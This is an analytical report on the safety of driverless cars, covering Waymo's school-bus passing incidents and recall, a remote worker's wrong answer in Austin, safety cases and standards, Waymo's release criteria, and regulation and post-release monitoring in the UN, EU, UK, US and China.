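California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, as Luu notes in a summary of the law firm's findings. In November, Cruise recalled its software so that a car would stay where it was after such a collision. Cruise never resumed driverless service, so the repair had no comparable test on the road.

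### Waymo and stopped school buses

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights, and to stay stopped while children get on or off. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began to stop or slow down for such buses and then drive past them. Nobody has reported an injury. The main events were:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo puts a new software release on most of its fleet |
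| 22 September | A Waymo car in Atlanta drives round a stopped school bus |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an evaluation |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction on all affected cars |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall covering 3,067 vehicles |
| 12 January 2026 | A Waymo car in Austin passes a bus after a remote worker's wrong answer |
| 6 November | NHTSA opens a query into whether the correction worked |

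In Atlanta, a Waymo car approached a stopped school bus from a side street and stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and continued past the extended stop arm on the other side (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). In Austin, the school district documented 19 incidents and asked Waymo to stop driving at pick-up and drop-off times. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf whether it would do so. Michigan Public (2025) quotes the district's letter about one car that drove past moments after a student had crossed in front of it, "while the student was still in the road".

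NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's own explanation, which attributes the behaviour to a conflict between two aims. Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This feature had caused no such trouble until the new release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. The software could then judge that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and move the car out of the way.

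In these cases the car had detected the bus and begun to yield to it. It wrongly predicted what other people intended to do, then prioritized clearing the way over staying stopped. Waymo's fix reversed that priority for buses with flashing lights or an extended stop arm. The original priority is questionable even if the prediction was right, because staying stopped delays the bus only a little, whereas passing it can kill a child who steps out from behind it. Waymo said in the recall report that the sensors and software for avoiding people remained fully functional while the car drove past. That would make a collision less likely, but a child hidden from view could still step out too late for the car to stop.

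This case shows how an update can weaken the evidence from miles driven before it. The cars already had the feature for making way, and a change to the prediction software made it hazardous. Engineers could have staged the situation on a track or in a simulator before the release, but a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a success. The bus would have had to stay there long enough for the car to decide it was in the way.

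While monitoring its fleet in October, Waymo detected an increased rate of such events, and it began installing the correction on 5 November. The new release had been in wide use for about nine weeks by the time every car had the correction. At the two million miles a week that NHTSA reported, the fleet drove about 18 million miles in that time without a collision related to the fault.

### A wrong answer from Michigan

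Once a driverless car has stopped, its software has time to request help from a person. In remote assistance, someone elsewhere provides information or advice while the software continues to drive. The person's answer then becomes part of how the system weighs harm.

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January. An empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The car sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended.

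The car behaved correctly at first, and the person made the error, for reasons the NTSB has not yet determined. The question may have contributed, since "No" could mean either that the vehicle was not a school bus or that its signals were off. The system's design also matters, because it let one answer override a good reason to wait.

Suppose, with invented figures, that the software is 95 per cent sure that a bus is showing its stop signals, and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 98 per cent of the time. If the worker says "No", either the signals are on and the worker is wrong (probability 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.019), or the signals are off and the worker is right (0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049). The chance that the signals are on is therefore still 0.019 / (0.019 + 0.049), or 28 per cent. A careful system would keep waiting or ask a second person. The NTSB's account does not give the software's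 confidence, so nobody outside Waymo can yet say how strong its evidence was.

Even good evidence about the software alone does not cover the remote workers' part of the system. A developer can test that part before release by sending the workers recorded scenes and counting their errors. The test should use the same wording, video quality and time pressure as real operation, and include what the car does after a wrong answer.

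Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger vehicles with human drivers. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports Waymo's claim that its November update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses. Since human drivers make the same mistake, the claim could be true even if the cars still fall short of a competent driver, who would wait.

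### What a recall can establish

A mechanic can check that a recalled car has its new brake hose. A company can also easily confirm that every car has new software, but finding out whether the faulty behaviour has stopped is much harder. Waymo had updated all its cars more than three weeks before it filed the December recall, so the filing recorded a completed installation but could not show how the new version would perform over the following school year.

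Axios reports that Austin's school district told NHTSA of five further incidents in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software. Some of those cars may still have had the old version, because the update reached the fleet gradually until 17 November. The old version is a less likely explanation for later incidents. The 12 January incident came almost two months after the update, and the NTSB is also investigating one from 25 March, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin*. Phil Koopman concluded that the recall had not fully addressed the issue (Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*).

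NHTSA's query of 6 November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. The agency found that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the correction. It will assess whether the correction was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that a query is not a finding that the repair failed, and that NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential.

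Without that total, "most" is hard to interpret, because the corrected software has been in use for much longer than the faulty release. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents in 18 million miles before the correction and 60 in 150 million miles after it. Most incidents would have happened after the correction, even though the rate would have fallen from 2.2 to 0.4 per million miles. The share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally would be a better measure than incidents per mile, because cars meet no such buses at night or in the holidays. Waymo could calculate this share from its logs but has not published it.

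NHTSA's finding shows that the cars continued to pass stopped buses, but the correction may still have done what it was meant to do. Waymo removed one cause, the software's preference for making way, while the incident of 12 January had a different cause: a remote worker's wrong answer. A recall can repair the fault that engineers have identified and still leave children in danger. To test the repair properly, a regulator would have to look for the dangerous behaviour, whatever its cause.

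A company can also respond by limiting where its cars drive. Waymo restricted freeway driving during its later recall over construction zones, according to NHTSA. An outsider can check such a restriction immediately, and the company can impose it without understanding every cause of the fault.

### No recorded choice between people

None of these cases was a dilemma crash, nor were any in the other American investigations from 2025 and 2026 considered here, including those into the Santa Monica collision and the construction zones. Jones's *Avride under investigation for self-driving taxi crashes* describes an NHTSA investigation into 16 crashes in Austin and Dallas, all with a human supervisor in the car. Avride's cars changed lanes badly, responded poorly to other vehicles and hit stationary objects, and one person suffered a minor injury. In the crash closest to a dilemma, a taxi merged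 into a van while avoiding a truck, but Jones does not report that people in both vehicles were at risk or that the taxi had no safe path.

This null result applies only to the investigations named here and cannot show how rare dilemma crashes are. Investigators usually start from an injury, a complaint or a video and focus on why the car behaved as it did. They could therefore class a dilemma crash as an ordinary collision.

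Selecting cases by outcome also makes it hard to judge a rule from the case in which it failed. The Tempe log shows the harm Uber's braking delay caused on one evening, but not how many needless emergency stops the delay had prevented or whether any of those stops would have caused a crash. The rule against softening an unavoidable impact is easier to condemn, because braking earlier would plainly have reduced the harm. But a regulator cannot determine from three well-documented failures at three companies how often software misjudges harm, or whether faulty detection is a more common cause than faulty ranking.

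Most of the evidence also comes from the company under investigation. In Tempe, the NTSB could check the car's speed against Volvo's own recorders, but it depended on Uber for the record of the software's labels and predictions. The school bus cases were easier to check from outside because Austin's buses carry cameras that film passing vehicles, although the footage can prove only that a car went past, not why the software allowed it.

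To investigate a crash in which every available path endangered someone, the NTSB would also need the planning software's risk estimate for each path. Uber's system logged how it classified objects and where it predicted they would move, in a form investigators could read. A network trained end to end may produce no comparable record unless its developer builds one in before release.

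## Safety cases, standards and official approval

No single kind of evidence can show that a driverless car is ready for release. A track test covers a few situations well, a simulator covers many situations but with simulated people, and a crash record exists only once the cars are in service. A developer has to combine this evidence, and anyone who approves the car has to check that it fits together. The usual method is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

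### The parts of a safety case

Engineers start a safety case with a broad claim, for example that a car can carry passengers in central Phoenix without unreasonable risk. They divide it into smaller claims until a test, an analysis or a record can support each one, and at every step they explain why the smaller claims are enough to support the larger one. They also state the context, such as the software version and the operational design domain, so that readers can tell when the argument no longer applies.

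According to *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022), major accidents and growing complexity led industries to adopt safety cases. Britain's offshore industry did so after the explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. Many engineers now draw safety cases in a notation that the University of York developed in the 1990s from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's account of informal argument.

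New information can defeat the conclusion of such an argument even if all its evidence is accurate. Suppose a developer claims that its car stops after dark for pedestrians who step out from between parked vehicles, and supports this with 200 successful runs using a dummy. An assessor who knows the IIHS tests will ask whether the dummy wore reflective strips. If it never did, the 200 runs are still valid evidence, but they don't support the claim for a road worker wearing them. The developer can run more tests, change the software or narrow the claim. Engineers call this kind of doubt a defeater, and a good safety case lists the known defeaters with a response to each.

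The people who write a safety case usually want it to succeed. In *Building a Credible Case for Safety*, a paper from Waymo, Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues (2023) acknowledge the concern that safety cases tend to collect favourable evidence. Waymo therefore gives the writing to safety experts who did not develop the methods under review, and another internal reviewer checks it for bias. This separation should help, but outsiders cannot judge how well it works because the paper explains how Waymo builds its safety case but does not include the case itself.

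### What the standards add

Several published standards help a developer decide what a safety case has to cover:

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Harm from faults in electronics and software |
| ISO 21448 | Harm from a system that works as built but has a wrong specification or too little capability |
| UL 4600 | How to build and assess the safety case for an autonomous product |
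| ISO/TS 5083 | Design, verification and validation of a complete automated driving system |
| ISO 39003 | Ethical questions to consider when designing a car's decision-making |
| IEEE 7000 | A process for turning people's values into engineering requirements |

Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each dangerous fault by how severe the injury could be, how often the car is in a situation where the fault matters, and how easily someone could still prevent the harm. Together, the ratings give a level from A to D, with D requiring the strictest development and testing. Total brake failure in city traffic would normally get a D, especially in a car with no driver to pull the handbrake.

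The failures in Tempe and San Francisco were different because no component had broken. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* that ISO 21448 covers two weaknesses of this kind. The specification may be incomplete or wrong, as when Uber's software made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Or the system may lack the technical ability to cope with its operational design domain, as when a car does not brake for a dummy in reflective strips. ISO 21448 is therefore the more useful of the two standards for showing that a system detects people and estimates harm well.

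UL 4600, an American standard, requires developers to produce a safety case and provides long lists of hazards for assessors to check, but it doesn't set a minimum level of safety. ISO/TS 5083, published in 2025, combines the earlier work for automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4.

None of these documents gives an engineer a rule for ranking manoeuvres. ISO 26262 defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts", as Favarò and colleagues note, but it does not specify those concepts. ISO 39003 deals with ethics directly, but it offers guidance on what to consider without prescribing the outcome of any decision.

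IEEE 7000 goes further towards testable requirements. A design team asks the people affected what they value, ranks the answers, and derives requirements that engineers can trace to the finished product. If cyclists say they value room, for example, the team might require the car to leave a gap of 1.5 metres when overtaking, which testers could measure. However, a company could follow the whole process and still adopt a requirement that cyclists consider unjust. Compliance is evidence that the developer took the question seriously, which is weaker than evidence that it found an acceptable answer.

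### Waymo's twelve criteria

*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed public account of how a company decides to release new software. It lists twelve criteria that Waymo reviews before each release: system safety, cybersecurity, verification and validation, collision avoidance testing, predicted collision risk, impeded progress, compliance with traffic rules, interactions with vulnerable road users, high-severity assessment, conservative severity estimates, risk management, and field safety. Each criterion forms a branch of Waymo's safety case. Some criteria measure how the car drives, and others check whether engineers have finished a process, such as analysing every known hazard.

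Two of the criteria use evidence covered in earlier sections. Collision avoidance testing compares the software with a reference driver such as NIEON. Predicted collision risk uses real and simulated collisions to estimate the crash rate at each level of severity, then compares that rate with a human benchmark.

For vulnerable road users, Waymo gathers notable events involving pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists from all the other criteria and judges them together. This makes it harder for good results with cars to hide bad results with cyclists. The judgement is qualitative, though, and the targets vary with the context. An assessor would also want separate results for each group, and for child pedestrians.

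In its high-severity assessment, Waymo looks for situations that could cause serious injuries. It checks how many of the foreseeable ones its tests cover, how the software performs in them, and how often new ones still turn up. The rate of new discoveries suggests how many remain unknown. A standard statistical method, which Waymo does not say it uses, estimates the share of future events that will be of a new type by dividing the number of types seen exactly once by the total number of events recorded. If engineers had recorded 1,000 serious conflicts and 20 types had occurred only once, about 2 per cent of future conflicts would be of a type nobody had seen.

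This criterion comes closest to covering dilemma crashes, but Waymo prioritizes situations by frequency, starting with those above a certain share of each group. It has not published that share. A pedestrian stepping out while a cyclist rides alongside might be too rare to be prioritized, even though every car in the fleet needs to be able to respond to it.

Under the criterion on conservative severity estimates, engineers rate each software bug by the worst harm it could plausibly cause instead of the harm it has caused so far. A car that drives past a stopped school bus may have injured nobody, but the bug would get a high rating because it could plausibly kill a child. This approach is sensible because serious crashes are rare, but it depends on someone noticing the bug and recognising it as one. Uber's rule against braking hard when a collision was unavoidable worked as its engineers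 intended, so a search for bugs might have missed it.

None of the twelve criteria directly tests whether the planner ranks people acceptably. Favarò and colleagues also leave out the numerical targets because, they say, industry and regulators must first agree on which measures to use. They warn that the criteria are not sufficient without the processes behind them. No criterion formally takes priority over another. A committee of senior managers weighs all the results and makes a recommendation to a safety board, which decides. A weak result for cyclists would not automatically stop a release, although Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked or restricted releases.

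The safety board also decides how to release the software. It can prohibit driving in dense fog, cap the number of miles driven, or start with a few cars. If an update doubled the rate of injury crashes, releasing it to a twentieth of Waymo's fleet would cause an average of about 0.5 additional injury crashes in four weeks, compared with 11 if the whole fleet received it.

### What outside auditors checked

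Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, had audited its safety case and remote assistance programmes. For the safety case programme, the auditors read Waymo's policies on how staff write claims and choose evidence, then interviewed employees to check whether they followed these policies. They confirmed that the programme met an industry guideline on assessing safety cases and ISO 15026-2, the international standard for assurance cases. For remote assistance, they reviewed the training and watched the operation for several days. Waymo (2024) had reported an earlier TÜV SÜD review of its work with police and fire services.

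These audits are useful evidence that Waymo has an orderly process and that its staff follow it, but much weaker evidence that the claims in the safety case are true. Waymo mentions no independent driving tests in its announcement, and no review of the targets the software had to meet. An auditor could confirm that Waymo had assigned an owner to every claim about cyclists without checking whether the cars pass cyclists safely.

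Waymo said in November 2025 that its cars do not rely solely on what remote assistance workers tell them. Two months later, one of its cars in Austin passed a loading school bus after a remote worker gave it a wrong answer. Waymo's announcement mentions no test of how its cars handle wrong answers. One wrong answer does not discredit an audit, since no training prevents every mistake.

### An ethics argument for a taxi service

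Porter and colleagues extend the safety case to ethics. The top claim in their argument pattern, PRAISE, is that a system's use will be ethically acceptable in its intended context, meaning that no affected group could reasonably reject the decision to deploy it. They illustrate the pattern with an imaginary robotaxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide.

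The team first lists everyone affected: passengers, pedestrians and residents, workers, the developer, the operator and the city council. It then draws up three tables covering the benefits to each group, the risks of harm, and the constraints on people's autonomy, such as being unable to stop a malfunctioning car. Each table records how likely these effects are and how much they matter.

The team compares the tables to judge whether the distribution is fair. It looks for combinations that Porter and colleagues consider unacceptable, such as a group that bears risk and gets no benefit, or one that gets very little benefit and no compensation. If changing the car or the service cannot remove such a combination, the working assumption is that the service should not go ahead. The team also checks whether the service would deepen existing inequalities. Finally, representatives of the groups discuss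 what remains, moving between their intuitions, general principles and practical facts until all can endorse the result without an unpalatable compromise.

The method could expose problems that don't show up in a crash rate. If a car keeps slightly closer to cyclists to protect its passengers, the tables would show added risk to the cyclists with no benefit to them, and the developer would have to justify that risk or make the car leave them more room.

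Porter and colleagues present a conceptual model but do not say how to carry out the analysis at each stage or how much residual risk is tolerable. Choosing representatives is also difficult. A taxi company can easily find its passengers, but the pedestrians at risk include everyone who might walk through the area. Porter and colleagues recognise that powerful groups may dominate the discussion, and one remedy they suggest is that participants imagine not knowing which group they belong to. This may improve the discussion, but an approval authority would still have to decide whether an objection was reasonable.

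### A fragment on personal characteristics

The European ban on weighting people by personal characteristics shows how a safety case would work on a narrow question. Suppose a developer claims that, once a risk to life is unavoidable, its software never chooses a manoeuvre because of anyone's personal characteristics. It has to specify the software version, the cities and the characteristics, since the rule itself contains no list. Say it names age, sex, skin tone, disability and apparent social status. It could then divide the claim into five:

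| Sub-claim | Available evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| No code, training reward or label weighs people by these characteristics | Review of the code, rewards and training data | A network can learn a preference from recorded driving that nobody intended |
| The car may use age to drive more carefully, but not to choose who is hit | Inspection of the planner's inputs, and proof where a written rule controls the switch | Height and gait reveal age, and a network trained end to end may have no such switch |
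| Changing only one characteristic does not change the manoeuvre | Paired simulations with generated sensor data | Children have no realistic match among adults, and the simulator may draw some people badly |
| Differences in detection do not put some groups at greater risk | Miss rates, confidence scores and first-detection distances by group for the complete car | Test data contain few people from some groups, and no agreed limit on the difference exists |
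| All of this remains true after each update | Repeated tests, and records from the fleet | Real dilemma crashes are too rare to confirm the results |

The paired simulations provide the strongest evidence. As an earlier section showed, if 1,000 pairs show no difference, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that a characteristic changes the manoeuvre in fewer than 0.3 per cent of similar cases. But the developer is testing five characteristics, and with a 5 per cent chance of error on each, the chance of at least one error could reach 25 per cent. To keep that total at 5 per cent, the developer needs 99 per cent confidence for each characteristic. That takes about 1,530 pairs for each, or some 7,700 in all, which a simulator can easily run.

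The safety argument is weakest for children. Paired tests work poorly for them, so the developer has to rely mainly on the other sub-claims. Yet children also need the argument most, because research detectors missed them far more often than they missed adults.

Combining the sub-claims also lowers confidence. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the five may be only 75 per cent sure that all five are true. The loss is smaller if the doubts overlap, but then one flaw can undermine more than one set of results. This would happen if the developer used the same flawed simulator before release and after every update.

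The developer could narrow its claim, for instance to adults in daylight, which would be more honest than making a broad claim with weak support. But the rule forbids "any" such weighting, so the approval authority would have to decide whether the narrower claim is enough. Even a complete argument would not cover the rest of the ranking, and the developer would need a separate branch of the argument to show that the car does not put its passengers' safety ahead of other people's.

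### The UN regulations

The two global texts of June 2026 make the safety case part of official approval. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale and recognises approvals from the other countries. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 has much the same content but also suits countries such as the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Each country has to write it into national law. On the United Nations timetable, Regulation No. 185 is still a draft in late 2026.

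Under these rules the manufacturer must have an audited safety management system, a set of procedures for finding and controlling risks from design until the last car leaves the road. The manufacturer must also present a safety case for the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes validation through virtual, track and real-world testing, and the manufacturer must show that each test environment is credible enough for the purpose. After release, the manufacturer must monitor the cars and report on their performance.

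Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* reports that a system must not pose an unreasonable risk and must drive no worse than a "competent and careful" person would. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft, notes that the text sets no single performance figure.

A proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have manufacturers explain how they determine what a competent and careful driver would do. They could use a reference driver, rules of good behaviour or a combination, and none would be presumed better. This flexibility is reasonable, because a lorry on a motorway and a taxi outside a school need different comparisons. But it also allows manufacturers to choose a comparison that suits them. A comparison like the one for the Santa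 Monica crash can favour either the car or the model driver, depending on how fast the model driver is assumed to approach.

Mutual recognition makes the choice more important, because if one country's authority accepts a lenient comparison, cars with its approval can be sold in other countries that apply the regulation. Common guidance could reduce this risk. The working party on automated vehicles submitted a guidance document to the UN forum's November session, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It covers the structure of safety cases, approaches to testing, and monitoring after release.

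The working party has also begun to discuss networks trained end to end. Japan has proposed that regulators first identify the problems these networks raise and then consider specific requirements. It says it is hard to see how such a system reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find the cause of an accident. All three problems would make it harder to assess a safety case about how a car weighs harm.

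### The European Union and the United Kingdom

The EU already approves driverless vehicles under a 2022 regulation. The manufacturer documents its safety concept, and a national authority examines it, audits the safety management system and tests the vehicle. The Joint Research Centre's published interpretation of the regulation explains how manufacturers can show that they comply. This guidance helps authorities treat similar evidence alike, but it cannot settle questions that the regulation leaves open, such as whether crash decisions should take into account the number of people at risk.

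The manufacturer also proposes its own acceptance criteria. A footnote in the 2022 text gives the example of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At an average of 25 mph, that is one death per 250 million miles, well below the American rate of about one per 92 million miles that Kalra and Paddock used. Demonstrating this by test driving alone would take about 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night. The manufacturer therefore has to support the figure mainly with other evidence.

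*A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* finds that the regulation does not make clear how manufacturers should handle anything beyond net accident statistics. They can compare a predicted death rate with the figure of 1 in 10 million hours, but no comparable figure exists for how fairly the car distributes risk.

Britain passed the Automated Vehicles Act in 2024 and plans to bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027. The act requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and their use should make the roads safer overall. A car could meet the first aim but work against the second, for example by drawing passengers away from buses, which are safer than even carefully driven cars.

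The act also makes it a crime to give regulators false safety information or to withhold information they need. This addresses the kind of problem seen at Cruise, whose first account to the authorities left out that its car had dragged the pedestrian. A safety case depends on the evidence in it, and an assessor can rarely tell from the document when evidence is missing.

Before the act, the engineering company HORIBA MIRA (2023) proposed that a developer submit a report describing the vehicle and its operation, the safety analysis, the tests and the management system. The developer would also have to argue in the report that all of this is enough. Without that argument, a regulator would have to work out for itself what a large set of test results proved.

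### The United States and China

US law lets manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards. Those standards cover equipment such as brakes and airbags, but none includes a test of how well an automated driving system drives. NHTSA can investigate and demand a recall after release, but no federal official has to approve the software beforehand.

NHTSA began updating its voluntary guidance in 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the new version may include chapters on safety cases, safety management, remote assistance, testing and behaviour after a crash. The public can comment until July 2027, so the final guidance is some way off. In January, the American delegate told the UN working party that the United States would publish the draft global regulation for public comment. This is a step towards a binding rule but does not commit the government to adopt one.

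California has more control. Companies need a permit from its motor vehicle department, which suspended Cruise's in 2023. Since July 2026, state law has also allowed police to send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. These notices should give regulators a better record of failures such as passing a stopped school bus, but they will not cover cases where a car drove legally but unsafely, such as by passing a cyclist too closely.

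China is writing its own regulation. Its delegate told the UN working party that the text draws on the draft global regulation and adds more detailed provisions. China's Ministry of Science and Technology also published ethical guidelines for research on driving automation in 2025. Such guidelines can influence how engineers design a planner, but an approval authority would need specific requirements to reject a car for weighing harm badly.

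### Monitoring after release

Since no safety case can anticipate everything, approval increasingly depends on what happens after the cars are on the road. Regulators want to learn about dangerous behaviour before it causes many injuries, so they are looking for warning signs that occur more often than crashes.

The European Commission presented a test of such indicators to the UN group in October 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The test used recordings of ordinary people's driving from an American study, including 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is no better than chance. A score of 0.883 means that the indicator rates a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88 per cent of the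 time.

This is a good result, but crashes are so rare that most alarms would be false. Suppose an indicator flags 80 per cent of crashes and 20 per cent of normal stretches, and one stretch in 100,000 contains a crash. It would flag about 25,000 harmless stretches for every crash it flags. A regulator could still use the indicator to see whether a fleet was getting worse from month to month. But both indicators mainly describe conflicts with another vehicle ahead, and neither would show whether a planner had chosen badly between two people.

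The rules on what to report matter as much as the indicators. A proposal for the UN guidance, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would describe a reportable performance problem as one that affects the system's ability to drive within its declared domain. It also refers to events beyond "expected variability". A sudden failure to brake would clearly qualify, but a planner that had always passed cyclists slightly too close might not, because the manufacturer would expect that behaviour.

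The European Transport Safety Council, a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, wants outsiders to be able to collect the data. In its comments on the draft EU regulation, it objected that monitoring would depend on the manufacturer's goodwill. It cited the diesel scandal, in which carmakers had designed engines to behave differently during emissions tests. A manufacturer could reply that raw recordings contain trade secrets and pictures of people who never agreed to be filmed. Regulators could address much of this objection by giving access to a few approved researchers. This would give the public a check on the companies, which the redacted American crash reports do not provide.

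### Average risk and self-assessment

Philip Koopman and the law professor William Widen object to approving driverless cars on the basis of average risk alone. They accept that a driverless car should cause less harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions, but they also want it to avoid shifting risk onto vulnerable people, drive without negligence, follow industry standards, and satisfy regulators on particular risks and on fairness.

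Suppose human drivers cause 100 injuries over some distance, two of them to children outside schools, and a driverless fleet causes 20 over the same distance, four of them to children outside schools. The fleet has cut injuries by 80 per cent but doubled the number of children hurt near schools. Few parents would accept the overall reduction as a justification for the increase near schools, particularly if the company could solve the problem by making its cars drive more slowly for half an hour each morning.

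Favarò and colleagues reply that a developer needs to consider both averages and individual behaviour. Their twelve criteria include traffic rules, vulnerable road users and severe outcomes alongside the predicted crash rate, so Waymo and its critics seem to agree on much of what a developer should assess. They differ more on what outsiders should be able to check. Without seeing the targets, nobody outside Waymo can tell how bad a result for cyclists would have to be to stop a release.

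Strict safety conditions for every group can also lead to more deaths overall. If a fleet would reduce total deaths over some distance from 100 to 70, but with ten more deaths among people outside its vehicles, refusing approval would mean 30 more deaths. A regulator could instead grant limited approval, allowing the cars on motorways first or requiring lower speeds near cyclists, and keep most of the benefit.

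Another problem is that the EU rules let manufacturers define the criteria for judging their own systems. ETSC argues that authorities should set the acceptable level of safety and that manufacturers should show that they meet it. In the rules' defence, the authority has to accept the manufacturer's criteria, and the manufacturer usually knows much more about its system than the authority does. A limit fixed in law could also become outdated quickly.

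The two positions are partly compatible. An authority could set the outcomes, such as a maximum rate of deaths and serious injuries for each group of road users, and let the manufacturer choose how to show that it meets them. UL 4600, which Koopman helped to write, also calls for an assessor who is independent of the design team. This assessor could challenge the manufacturer's safety argument but would have no authority to decide how much risk the public should bear.

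### Requirements without a matching test

ETSC also found that the draft EU rules set some requirements without making tests of them mandatory. The car had to anticipate danger, but none of the listed physical tests was designed to check this. It also had to recognise the limits of its operational design domain and respond safely, but testing this was optional. Most of the listed tests involved other vehicles, although the rules allowed driving in cities. ETSC asked for tests with cyclists in lane changes, at roundabouts and beside a turning car, and for more attention to wheelchairs and electric scooters.

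In the draft's tests that included pedestrians and cyclists, ETSC considered their speeds too low. In one crossing scenario, cyclists moved at up to 15 km/h and pedestrians at up to 5 km/h, which is half the speed of a running child.

Regulators have good reasons not to test everything. A fixed list of tests encourages manufacturers to prepare for those tests, and no list could include every street. The EU scheme expects the manufacturer and the authority to derive further scenarios from the operational design domain, and the UN rules deliberately rely more on the safety case than on pass marks. The effect of a requirement without a test depends on the skill and persistence of the people who assess the safety case.

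But some of the missing tests would be easy to run. To check anticipation, an authority could send the car past a row of parked vans 50 times and release a child-sized dummy on five runs chosen at random. On the other 45, it would record the car's speed and distance from the vans. It could then calculate how much of the road had places where, if a pedestrian had stepped out, the car could neither have stopped in time nor passed before she reached its path. The authority could fail a car for driving incautiously even if it never hit the dummy.
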